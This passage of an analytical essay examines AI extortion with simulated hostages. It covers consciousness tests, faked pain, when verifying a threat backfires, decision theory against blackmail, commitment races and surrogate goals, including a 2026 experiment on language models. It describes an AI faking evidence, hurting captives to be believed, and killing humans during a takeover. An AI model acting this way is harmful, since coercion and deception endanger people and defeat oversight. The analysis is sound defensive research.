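Even when the counterparty can see the program and knows that it ran, it still needs a way to decide whether the program produced a conscious being. The most developed method is in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. They worked out which features several scientific theories of consciousness would each require of a computer system, rather than relying on what an AI says about itself. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mind is conscious of information when a central workspace with limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the mind. Having specialised parts could therefore count as some evidence that a system is conscious, and having such a workspace that broadcasts to all of them could count as more.

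The report lists 14 such indicators. A system with more of them is a stronger candidate for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues found no strong candidates among the AI systems they examined, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. A shorter version of the method, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the indicators as a way to adjust one's degree of belief, which the payment rule requires.

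The 14 indicators concern consciousness in general. A program could have all of them without suffering, so the counterparty would also need a test for pain. Researchers often test for pain in animals by looking at behaviour, such as whether an injured animal guards a wound or seeks out painkillers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a fairly simple AI could pass most of these tests. If its developers gave it a virtual body and penalised it whenever certain sensors fired, it would learn to protect its limbs and look for virtual opioids that quietened the sensors. They see this as a reason to consider that such systems might have real welfare, but a counterparty facing a possible bluff could equally conclude that the tests are easy to pass.

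The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a further difficulty, the gaming problem, in their essay *What Has Feelings?* (2023). Unlike a crab guarding its wound, a language model has learned from huge amounts of human writing about feelings, so it can reproduce the signs of pain whether or not it feels any. Andrews and Birch were writing about systems that pick up these signs as a by-product of training, whereas a superintelligence bluffing about its hostages would be trying to fool the counterparty and would know every published test.

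The indicator method is harder to game because it looks at how a program works. If global workspace theory is correct, a program built to satisfy it would be conscious, not a fake. But the theory may be wrong or incomplete. Bostrom and Shulman point out that many existing theories, taken literally, would count extremely simple programs as conscious to some degree. A superintelligence that understood consciousness better than the counterparty could build a program with every indicator but no experience, or hide real suffering in a program with none of the indicators.

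An emulation that closely copies a human brain gives the AI less room for this. The counterparty could write the emulation program itself and ask the AI to supply only the brain file and a succinct proof that the program had run on it. The counterparty would then have good reason to expect the emulation to have whatever indicators the human brain has. It would not have this reason if the AI had designed the simulated people from scratch, because they might resemble humans only in their behaviour.

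Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, agrees that there are no universally accepted criteria for experience, but thinks this is a reason for caution. He imagines two exterminators about to fumigate a sealed building when one of them hears what might be knocking. They would be reckless to carry on just because the sound might be the wind. This argument is persuasive when the precaution is easy, like opening a door. But in the hostage case, the precaution would be to give in to the AI's extortion, and the AI can fake the evidence that a hostage exists.

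### If software cannot be conscious

The indicator method assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman also accept this, and conclude that a sufficiently accurate brain emulation would be conscious. jessicata gives an argument for this view from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and her behaviour never changes. If she ends up with no experience, her experience must have either faded gradually while she insisted nothing was wrong or vanished when a single neuron was replaced, and both seem hard to believe.

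The best-known opponent is the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. The man gives perfect answers by following the rules but doesn't understand them. Searle concludes that following a program doesn't by itself produce understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. He thinks consciousness needs the causal powers of a brain, or equivalent ones. Aaronson complains that Searle never explains what those powers are.

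The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He says that what brain cells do can't be cleanly separated from what they are, the way a program can be separated from its hardware. He also connects experience to how the brain keeps the body within the limits it needs to survive. Seth thinks computation alone is unlikely to produce consciousness, though he does not claim to have ruled out conscious software.

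Aaronson explores a position between these camps, without claiming it is true. On this view, a system can be conscious only if it continually amplifies microscopic events into lasting records, in a way that nobody can reverse or exactly copy. That would apparently exclude an emulation on an ordinary computer, because its owner could save it, copy it and run it again. If this view is right, the ease of copying that lets an AI claim millions of hostages is also evidence that none of them are conscious.

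For the payment rule, let *s* be the probability that a program of the kind the AI has can suffer. Suppose a perfect proof has removed every other doubt about whether the hostages are real. The probability *p* that they are real is then equal to *s*. In the running example, where paying lowers the chance of harm by 0.7, the counterparty should pay if

0.7 × *s* × *H* > *D* + *F*

If the counterparty is certain that software cannot suffer, *s* is 0 and so is the left side, however large *H* is, so it has no reason to pay anything. Even if the AI proved that it was torturing a trillion emulations, the counterparty would not believe that any of them suffered. Dave, the guard whom the AI threatened by suggesting that he might be a copy, could dismiss the threat if he held the same belief. If no program can be conscious, Dave can tell from his own experience that he isn't one. jessicata considers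 this a reason to doubt the belief, because it seems presumptuous to rule out living in a simulation based on a theory about minds.

Anything short of certainty gives much less protection. With a harm of 100 and a demand of 10, a counterparty that puts *s* at 10% should refuse, because the left side is only 7. But if the AI proves that it has ten million hostages instead of ten thousand, *H* rises to 100,000. The left side is then 700 even at an *s* of 1%, so without later threats the counterparty should meet the demand. Someone who only finds Seth more convincing than Bostrom is still vulnerable to large threats. Seth would be too, because he doesn't entirely rule out conscious software.

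A counterparty might also pretend to be certain that the prisoners can't feel anything. That claim, too, is easy to make without believing it, and an AI that could predict the counterparty's behaviour might not be fooled. If the AI did accept that simulations were useless as threats, it could go back to biological captives or grow living human brains in a laboratory, and neither Searle nor Seth would give the counterparty a reason to ignore those.

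## Is a counterparty better off refusing to check?

A counterparty that is being threatened does not always benefit from evidence such as photographs, blood samples or cryptographic proofs. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) points out that a threat is useless if it cannot reach its target. A parent's threat fails, for example, if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. Even when the target hears the threat, it often needs evidence that the threatener is committed. A caller can say that his gun is loaded, but he can't show it over the telephone.

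Schelling's example of somebody who loses by making contact comes from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, the acting ruler, plans to execute a prisoner. He could torture the man first but has no reason to. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo demands that she sleep with him and, when she refuses, threatens to torture her brother. The torture became useful to Angelo only once he had somebody to threaten with it, so she would have been better off if he had never learned who she was. An outsider that asks an AI for proof of life takes a similar risk, because the AI learns from the request that the outsider cares about the hostages and might answer differently if given evidence.

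### A game in which the ability to check is harmful

Suppose an AI has no hostages yet. At a cost of 2, it can capture some people and connect them to a machine that will hurt them at noon unless a payment of 10 arrives. Nobody can stop the machine any other way, including the AI. The harm would be a loss of 100 to the counterparty. (The figures in the hostage examples are again invented.)

If the counterparty can inspect the machine, it will pay, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. The AI expects this, so it builds the machine and makes a net gain of 8.

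If the counterparty cannot inspect anything, its answer can't depend on whether the machine exists. Building the machine would lower the AI's payoff by 2 without making payment any more likely, so the AI does better to send the same message and build nothing. The counterparty can work this out and ignore the message, so it loses nothing and the AI captures nobody. Being able to check therefore makes the counterparty 10 worse off.

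Game theorists say such information has negative value. On average, free information can't hurt a careful person who is deciding alone, because she can always ignore it. But it hurts the counterparty because the AI behaves differently when it knows the counterparty will be informed.

Refusing to check can help only if the refusal comes before the machine is running. After that, a counterparty that refuses to look and refuses to pay loses 100 instead of 10. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, makes the same point about leaving town to avoid a threat. Being out of reach may deter somebody from making a threat, but it does no good if he has already bound himself to carry it out. Schelling also offers a "perhaps impractical" suggestion for kidnappings, a law requiring that the victim's friends and relatives be confined immediately. Kidnappers would then have nobody to negotiate with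 and might stop kidnapping people.

The AI must also know that the counterparty cannot check. If the AI thinks there is a chance *r* that the counterparty will see the machine and pay, it expects to receive 10*r* from building it, so it builds whenever *r* is above 20%. If it has misjudged the counterparty, people suffer and nobody gains. For this reason, Schelling says, soldiers facing a riot should make it obvious that no messages are getting through, by avoiding eye contact and not blushing at insults. A counterparty might dismantle its telescopes and disband its inspectors where the AI can watch. Doing this secretly would be the worst choice, because the AI would keep making threats that the counterparty could no longer assess. The counterparty must also act before seeing any proof because, as Schelling notes, nobody can convincingly commit to forgetting something.

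### How a helpful informant can do damage

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives two formal examples of a related problem. In both, an AI adviser knows more than a defender and wants to help it against an attacker, but leaves the defender worse off because the attacker knows about the adviser.

In the first, the world is equally likely to be in state A or state B. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses action L or R. In each pair of payoffs, the defender's comes first.

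| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses correctly** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender declines to guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Defender guesses wrongly** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the adviser, the defender declines to guess because a wrong guess is so bad. The attacker's best response is then R, which gives the defender 3. If the adviser can privately tell the defender the state, the defender always guesses correctly. The attacker expects this and switches to L, so the defender gets only 2.

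According to the same table, a defender with an adviser that the attacker didn't know about would get 4. The information is valuable to the defender, and the damage comes from the attacker knowing that the defender has it. A counterparty might therefore want to check on hostages in secret, but that would be hard to hide from a superintelligence that can predict what the counterparty will do.

The adviser in the second example can speak only in public, and can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the adviser, the attacker doesn't know which it faces, so it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. If the adviser is present and the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10.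 The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5. This is the same unravelling argument as before, but here it hurts the side the adviser is trying to protect.

Both losses disappear if the adviser can commit beforehand to revealing nothing informative. Mattsson and colleagues show only that such games exist, and none of their examples involves hostages. Their result also requires games in which one side's gain is not always the other's loss, but extortion meets that condition. If the parallel holds, a trusted inspectorate that could certify that simulated hostages exist might help hostage-takers, even if its founders wanted only to expose bluffs.

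### Why would anyone look at the proof?

In 2010, readers of Stuart Armstrong's post about an AI that threatens copies of its guard discussed whether the guard could refuse to look at the AI's evidence. Wei Dai first suggested that humans had an advantage, because they might not be smart enough to follow a proof that the AI had committed itself, or could decline to read it. He then realised that another AI could decline as well. He said it was a big puzzle why anyone would make the effort to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one.

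Another reader replied that the AI might already have committed to carrying out its threat against anyone who refused to inspect its code. Dai agreed that he would inspect the code if he believed that. But he asked how he would have come to believe it, rather than believing that the AI had made no such commitment.

The AI could announce this second commitment, but the announcement alone wouldn't be credible, and to verify it the counterparty would have to look at the code it is avoiding. A third commitment, to punish anyone who won't examine the second, has the same problem, and so does every later one. The regress seems to stop only at something the counterparty believes without having chosen to look. For example, it might already know how this AI treated earlier victims, or the AI might display its evidence so widely that nobody could avoid seeing it.

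The AI has reason to make its second commitment if it expects the commitment to make the counterparty check, but not if it expects the counterparty to refuse regardless. Either expectation could turn out to be correct, so the AI's incentives don't settle the question.

The counterparty must then estimate *g*, the chance that the AI has hostages and will hurt them even if the counterparty never looks. A counterparty that neither looks nor pays loses 100*g* on average, while one that looks and finds a genuine commitment will pay 10. Looking away is therefore safer if *g* is below 10%. Above 10%, the counterparty has reason to pay without looking, and inspection is useful mainly because it might reveal a bluff and save the money. So the answer to Dai works only on a counterparty that already thought *g* was high enough to justify paying.

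### When one side is easier to read

Suppose the AI can predict a government perfectly, while the government cannot see into the AI. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the government, as the worse predictor, benefits from this difference. If the government has firmly resolved never to pay, the AI can see this and has no reason to threaten it. If the AI has firmly resolved to punish every refusal, the government can't see that, so the resolve has no effect on its answer. In effect, the government moves first. The AI's opacity makes it hard for the AI to prove its resolve to punish, just as it makes the hostages hard to verify.

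A counterparty gets this advantage only if it would actually hold firm. A president may sincerely announce that she will never pay, and the AI may correctly predict that she will give way after an hour of listening to the captives. The major Western powers made a similar promise in a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but according to *Factors of extortion scenarios* only the United States and Britain have kept it.

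A government that means what it says should want the AI to read its plans. Schelling mentions a similar idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who noticed that a country might want to protect foreign spies instead of prosecuting them, because they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that the country isn't preparing a surprise attack.

### Never giving in

Eliezer Yudkowsky told the same readers in 2010 that if he were the guard, he would always press the AI's reset button. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know this, so it would have no reason to make the threat. He thought the right general policy was obviously to ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides. But he said he wasn't sure how to derive it, because it relied on parts of decision theory that nobody had worked out yet.

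Decision theories differ over what an agent should compare when it chooses. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects given the agent's current situation. Once someone has made a credible threat, giving up 10 to avoid losing 100 has the best effects, so an agent that follows this theory gives in, unless doing so would invite enough further threats to outweigh the benefit. An AI that knows this has reason to threaten such an agent.

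An agent using Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory chooses as if its choice also determined what an accurate predictor had already foreseen. If the AI threatens only those it expects to give in, being an agent that refuses prevents the threat. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have looked best before any evidence came in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that such an agent might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible.

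If the AI believes that the counterparty has such a policy, it gains nothing by supplying proof, or by taking hostages in order to have something to prove, because the counterparty will refuse either way. In the game with the machine, the AI would save its 2. The counterparty can still examine whatever it likes, as long as the AI is sure that no finding will make the counterparty give in.

The danger in refusing is that the AI may misjudge the counterparty. Suppose the AI always threatens a counterparty known to pay, but threatens a committed refuser only by mistake, with probability *m*, and then carries out the threat. The payer loses 10 and the refuser loses 100*m* on average, so refusing is better if the AI makes this mistake less than 10% of the time. If the harm is 100,000 instead of 100, as in the earlier example with ten million hostages, the AI must make the mistake less than once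 in 10,000 times. A superintelligence might be that accurate about a person whose brain it had scanned, but it is less clear that it could be for an alien civilisation it had never met. The comparison somewhat favours the payer because it omits the further threats that paying would attract.

### When both sides commit first

An AI can adopt the opposite policy of punishing every refusal, even when the other party has already resolved to refuse. One of Armstrong's readers noticed that whoever makes their commitment known first seems to have the advantage. Anyone who expected to blackmail someone someday would therefore want to adopt this policy immediately.

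Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes where this could lead for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore who behaved badly in the past. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and cowards because they yield to anyone who has already committed. Each therefore wants to commit before the other. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw it out at once, they crash.

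The same danger arises in the running hostage example, where carrying out the threat lowers the AI's payoff by 5. An AI that hasn't committed to carrying out the threat won't do so, and the counterparty knows this. The counterparty's payoff is listed first.

| | AI commits to punishing refusal | AI does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterparty commits to refusing** | −100, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Counterparty does not commit** | −10, 10 | 0, 0 |

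If the AI has already committed, committing to refuse to check makes the counterparty 90 worse off. If the AI never commits, the policy makes no difference. The policy can help only by discouraging the AI from committing, so a counterparty that adopts it secretly takes the risk without the benefit. The AI should refrain from committing only if it thinks the counterparty is more than two-thirds likely to have committed already.

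According to Kokotajlo, who commits "first" in such a race depends on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it chooses, not on clock time. An AI can therefore do what Dai considered doing and refuse to find out whether the counterparty has resolved not to give in. If both sides refuse to learn what the other has resolved, both may commit.

Schelling describes a version in which two people bargain by letter. Each offer binds its writer when he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If the letters cross, the two are bound to incompatible positions. An AI and a counterparty many light years apart would be in much the same situation.

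Agents that only want to resist bullying can still end up fighting each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily, but they use different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that seems fair to one looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they go to all-out war. In a hostage crisis, such agents might disagree about whether an AI that wants payment to build its factories around a human settlement instead of on top of it is offering a trade or making a threat.

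Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to make such commitments could fail to see the disaster coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought it through. He also argues that brutal threats, which are fairly rare among humans, could be more common among AIs, because an AI can bind itself for life by altering its code, which a human can't do, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

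*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed method can stop a slight conflict between the two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

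Another approach is to look for safe Pareto improvements, changes that leave every party better off than its original strategy would have, however the original conflict would have turned out. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, acknowledges that the parties may prefer different improvements. They could then end up bargaining over which one to adopt.

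### What a counterparty gives up by not looking

Refusing to check can also protect bluffers. In the earlier example where 300 of the 1,000 AIs are holders and the counterparty pays every claim, a free and reliable test would cut its total loss from 13,000 to 6,000.

The same test can hurt the counterparty when holders are rare. In the earlier example, only 50 AIs are holders and unproven claims eventually stop. The test would let those 50 prove their claims and get paid, so the counterparty would lose 1,000 instead of nothing. Checking can therefore hurt a counterparty that would otherwise pay nobody, even though it helps one that would otherwise pay bluffers.

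A counterparty that never pays can still use evidence to plan a rescue. It might give the evidence only to the rescuers and keep it from the officials who could authorise a payment. Schelling describes governments separating income data in a similar way, because people will report their incomes honestly to a statistical agency only if they trust it not to tell the tax authorities. The hostage-taker would also have to trust the separation, or it would expect the proof to reach somebody who could pay.

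Checking is also necessary if the AI wants to end the crisis honestly. Schelling discusses a man who has a bear by the tail and dares not let go. Both would be better off if the bear could promise not to attack and prove that it meant it, perhaps by pulling out its own teeth and claws. But if the man refused to look, he would have to hold on forever. Similarly, an AI that had captured people for some other reason and now wanted to exchange them for peace could not prove its sincerity to a counterparty that accepted no evidence.

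Applying Yudkowsky's policy also requires evidence, because it treats blackmail and trade differently. One reader of Armstrong's post imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them and offers to stop in exchange for a concession. The policy is to refuse if the AI started the torture to extract the concession, but to accept if it started because it enjoys torture, since the deal would then benefit both sides. An AI that knew about the policy would claim to enjoy torture even if it only wanted leverage. The counterparty would therefore have to verify the AI's motives, which may be even harder than verifying its hostages.

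## Does the lack of proof protect the hostages or endanger them?

An AI deciding whether to take hostages has to consider what outsiders will be able to check. They might be able to confirm that the hostages exist before they answer the threat, and they might be able to confirm afterwards that the AI hurt them. The table gives the four combinations for an AI that is indifferent to humans and wants only payment. It is an inference from the running example, in which capturing people costs the AI 2 and hurting them costs it 5. (All the figures about hostages are again invented.)

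| | Outsiders can confirm the harm | Outsiders cannot confirm the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can confirm that the hostages exist** | Taking hostages can pay. Hurting them after a refusal can also pay, if it frightens later counterparties. | Taking hostages can pay. Hurting them does not, because the AI can spare them and say it hurt them. |
| **Outsiders cannot confirm that the hostages exist** | Taking hostages earns nothing from the first counterparty. Hurting them openly proves that they existed, which can pay later. | Neither pays. The AI can invent both the hostages and the harm. |

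The bottom left case is possible, because an AI could hide a town under a roof and later leave the bodies where a telescope would find them.

Hurting the hostages gets the AI nothing from the counterparty that has just refused, so it benefits the AI only if it makes later counterparties more willing to give in. If the AI expects to make ten more demands, each for 10, the harm must raise the chance of each payment by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If nobody can see the harm, it doesn't raise that chance at all, however many demands remain.

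### Harm that nobody can see

When outsiders can't tell real harm from a story about harm, an indifferent AI should choose whichever takes less effort, which will usually be the story. Similarly, if someone else pays the AI to carry out a threat but can't check whether it did, the AI can take the money and fake the harm.

But faking harm isn't always easier than inflicting it. As with a cryptographic proof of torture, the simplest way to make a convincing film of an emulated woman in agony may be to hurt her.

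The lack of proof can also endanger the hostages, because an AI that harms them in secret avoids damaging its reputation. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat can earn respect, as it does for the mafia or a school bully, but it probably hurts the threatener's reputation more often than it helps, because others become less willing to cooperate. Secrecy removes this restraint on an AI whose training has left it with a slight taste for cruelty, though it makes no difference to one with no interest in hurting anyone.

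Being useless as leverage does not make captives safe either. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart. He estimates that, if an AI takes over, this expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people and a 15% chance of killing everyone. His estimates would be much higher, but he thinks the AI is about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares a little or because outsiders would reward it.

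But doubt also seems to weaken the incentive to protect people, because outsiders who reward an AI for looking after humans have to check that it is doing so. An AI could accept a reward for maintaining a planet of contented people and send faked pictures instead. If outsiders expect this, they may not offer the reward, which would remove one of the AI's motives for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt doesn't discuss this problem, and it wouldn't affect an AI that cares about humans for its own reasons.

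### Hurting captives in order to be believed

If the counterparty doesn't believe the AI's threat, the AI could hurt one captive where the counterparty can see. This would be evidence that it has at least one captive and is willing to harm any others. The AI might also prefer this to releasing a captive, who could then describe the prison.

Visible harm will convince the counterparty only if faking the same scene wouldn't be worthwhile for a bluffer. Suppose each unit of harm takes a holder 0.5 units of resources to inflict and a bluffer 2 to fake, and that the demand is worth 10. A holder then has to inflict 5 units of harm to make faking not worthwhile. If better technology halves the resources needed for faking, the holder has to inflict 10 units. If faking takes only 0.6 per unit, the holder has to inflict about 17. Once faking takes less than 0.5 per unit, a bluffer can fake any amount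 of harm with fewer resources than a holder needs to inflict it, so the harm can't show which one the counterparty faces, and the holder has no reason to start.

In this example, the AI becomes more cruel as harm gets harder to verify, until faking harm is easier than inflicting it and the cruelty stops. A counterparty might avoid the worst of this by announcing beforehand that it will disregard injuries and accept only the handover of living captives as evidence, but this would work only if the AI believed the announcement.

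### An AI that has already bound itself

The argument that a lack of proof protects the hostages depends on the AI deciding whether to hurt them after it learns what outsiders can see. An AI that has connected its captives to an unstoppable machine no longer has that choice. It may have built the machine expecting an inspection that never happened or came too late.

Being unobservable might also fail to protect the hostages if the AI wants to influence the distant agents in Greenblatt's notes, which cannot communicate with it but can predict what it will do. If their predictions are accurate, faking the harm wouldn't influence them, because they would predict the fake too. The AI might therefore carry out its threats even in complete secrecy. This is about as speculative as anything in the subject.

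### When a true threat looks like a bluff

Hurting hostages leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. In the running example, the AI would do better to accept a payment of 1 than to lose 5 by carrying out its threat, and a counterparty certain of the harm would do better to pay 99 than to lose 100. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why states that face a similar choice ever fight. War destroys things, so both sides should prefer some division of the disputed territory to fighting over it.

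One of his answers is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A state knows better than its rival how strong it is and how much it is willing to suffer, but it gains by exaggerating both, so its rival discounts its claims even when they are true.

Fearon's example is the July crisis of 1914. On 18 July Germany's secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia would issue such warnings whether or not it meant to fight, so the warnings barely changed their minds, but Russia did fight.

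A counterparty makes the same mistake when it takes an AI that really holds hostages for a bluffer. In the earlier equilibrium, where some AIs bluff and the counterparty pays only a tenth of the time, 36 or 37 of the 50 holders would hurt their hostages. If the counterparty could recognise the holders and pay them, only about 5 would.

That comparison assumes there are 50 holders in either case. But an AI that expects disbelief may never capture anyone, so doubt can protect people who are still free. For people the AI already holds, especially those connected to the machine, doubt increases the danger because it makes a refusal more likely.

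Proving that the hostages exist would not remove the danger either, because the AI doesn't know how much the counterparty would pay for them. Suppose it thinks the most the counterparty would pay is equally likely to be 20 or 70. If it demands 20, it gets 20. If it demands 70, it gets 70 half the time and loses 5 by hurting the hostages the other half, for an average of 32.5. It therefore demands 70, and the hostages have an even chance of being hurt although nobody doubts that they are real.

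Asking the counterparty how much it would pay doesn't help, because it would say 20 in either case. Similarly, in Fearon's model, a state choosing how much territory to seize ignores its rival's claims about being willing to fight, and often does best to seize enough to create some risk of war.

### Giving the AI something harmless to threaten

Misjudgements like these would matter much less if carrying out a threat hurt nobody. Surrogate goals are meant to achieve this. A surrogate goal is added to an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent's owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

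In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him her money. Alice has prepared for such threats by giving herself a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him because the sphere horrifies her, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. In the hostage case, the counterparty would have the aversion, and the AI could make its threat without capturing anyone.

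The new threat has to be about as attractive to the AI as the old one. If it is less attractive, the AI will go back to threatening people, and if it is much more attractive, the counterparty invites extortion. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that this balance is hard to strike because the threatener may know things about its costs that the victim does not. Suppose making the sphere costs the AI 5, secretly hurting hostages costs it 3, and the counterparty refuses one demand in five. If the counterparty would pay 10 to protect the hostages, it must be willing to pay slightly more than 10.5 to prevent the sphere, or the AI won't prefer that threat. The counterparty can't observe what hurting hostages costs the AI, so it has to guess how much extra to offer.

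Surrogate goals also have to be credible. If Bob thinks that Alice's aversion is a ruse, he will threaten to kill her as before, leaving her no better or worse off than if she had never adopted the goal. Bob can tell that Alice wants to live by watching her avoid danger every day, but a good surrogate goal should have no effect on ordinary behaviour, so he may never see any sign of it. Alice could demonstrate the goal by spending money on tracking down platinum spheres, but that would waste her resources. Baumann hopes that advanced AIs could demonstrate their goals by letting others simulate them or by being transparent from the start. In the hostage case, the counterparty would need to be transparent, while the AI could remain opaque.

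*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) applies the same idea to two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each sends a representative who can demand the desert or give way. If both demand it with an army, they fight a war and each country loses 3. The two parliaments don't know how their representatives will play this game, but they can agree to send them without armies and instruct them to treat a clash of demands as a war. The representatives face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs, so they should act as they would have with armies. But if both now demand the desert, each country gains 1. The agreement requires instructions that are binding and visible to both sides.

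Visibility is hard to arrange when a human government makes the decisions, because nobody can inspect the minds involved. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. For example, two countries could agree in advance what each combination of moves would mean for a territory, then write their moves down on paper. Anyone could then see whether they kept to the agreement. That might work for territory or payments, but not for the treatment of captives on a hidden computer.

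A related proposal from the Center on Long-Term Risk is that when negotiations between AIs fail, they simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. In a hostage crisis, the simulation would have to leave out the hostages, or it might hurt the people it was meant to protect.

Both sides would also have to remain able to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt such a goal. The organisation also suspects that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent that no longer has much to lose could make more aggressive demands.

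### Testing surrogate goals on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. In one of the 101 scenarios they wrote with GPT-4's help, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost it. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in to the second threat exactly as often as it used to give in to the first.

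The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model to answer the burning threat as it would have answered the original.
- **Three steps.** In separate conversations, the model decided whether a message contained a burning threat, translated it into an ordinary threat, and answered the translation without knowing where it came from.
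- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This was the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the second step.

They ran each scenario 20 times on each model and compared how often the models gave in. Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step methods were close behind, and prompting did much worse.

The ranking changed when the researchers looked for side effects. They wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and prompting by a little over 5 when the model reasoned before answering and more than 10 when it didn't. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while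 GPT-4's scores held up. The researchers therefore favour the three-step method, although GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that they got answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These models were about two years old when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Much more capable models have since replaced them. The models also needed some coaching before the experiment could begin. Some seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The experiments show that a model can treat a harmless threat much like a harmful one, but the researchers didn't test whether a threatener would believe that it does.

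### Would the AI rather burn its own property?

Outsiders can see an AI destroy a data centre even if they can't see into its computers. Most counterparties would welcome the destruction, so the AI gains nothing by threatening it. But if a counterparty had a surrogate goal of preventing the destruction, the AI could threaten to destroy the data centre without having to prove that it holds hostages.

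Suppose the counterparty considers losing the data centre as bad as harm to the hostages, and values avoiding either at 100. In the earlier example, it would pay at most 3.5 to prevent unproven harm to hostages that it thought had a 5% chance of being real. If it thinks the AI is just as likely to carry out the new threat, it would pay up to 70 to save the data centre, which certainly exists. The AI would much prefer to threaten the data centre, but so would every other AI that owned one, and the counterparty's willingness to pay would make it far easier to extort.

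It could avoid this by treating the data centre's destruction as a loss of 5, the same weight it had given the unproven threat. The most it would pay is then still 3.5, and raising that slightly should persuade the AI to threaten the data centre instead of humans. Baumann suggests that threateners might explain surrogate goals to their future victims in return for slightly better terms.

This arrangement could fail if an AI can prove that it has hostages by releasing one. That AI could demand up to 70 for the rest, so it would have no reason to accept a surrogate worth 3.5. If the counterparty offered a more generous surrogate to any AI that could present a captive, AIs would again have a reason to capture people. The counterparty would have to base its offer on whether an AI could take hostages, without requiring the AI to take any, and nobody seems to have worked out how to do that.

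A bluffer would also have less reason to switch. It loses nothing if the counterparty ignores its claim about hostages, but if it threatens to burn a data centre and then doesn't, everyone can see that it backed down. An AI that means to carry out its threats would rather threaten the data centre, because the next counterparty would see the fire but not the harm to hidden hostages. If surrogate goals became common, a growing share of claims about hidden hostages would therefore come from bluffers, and counterparties would have more reason to ignore them.

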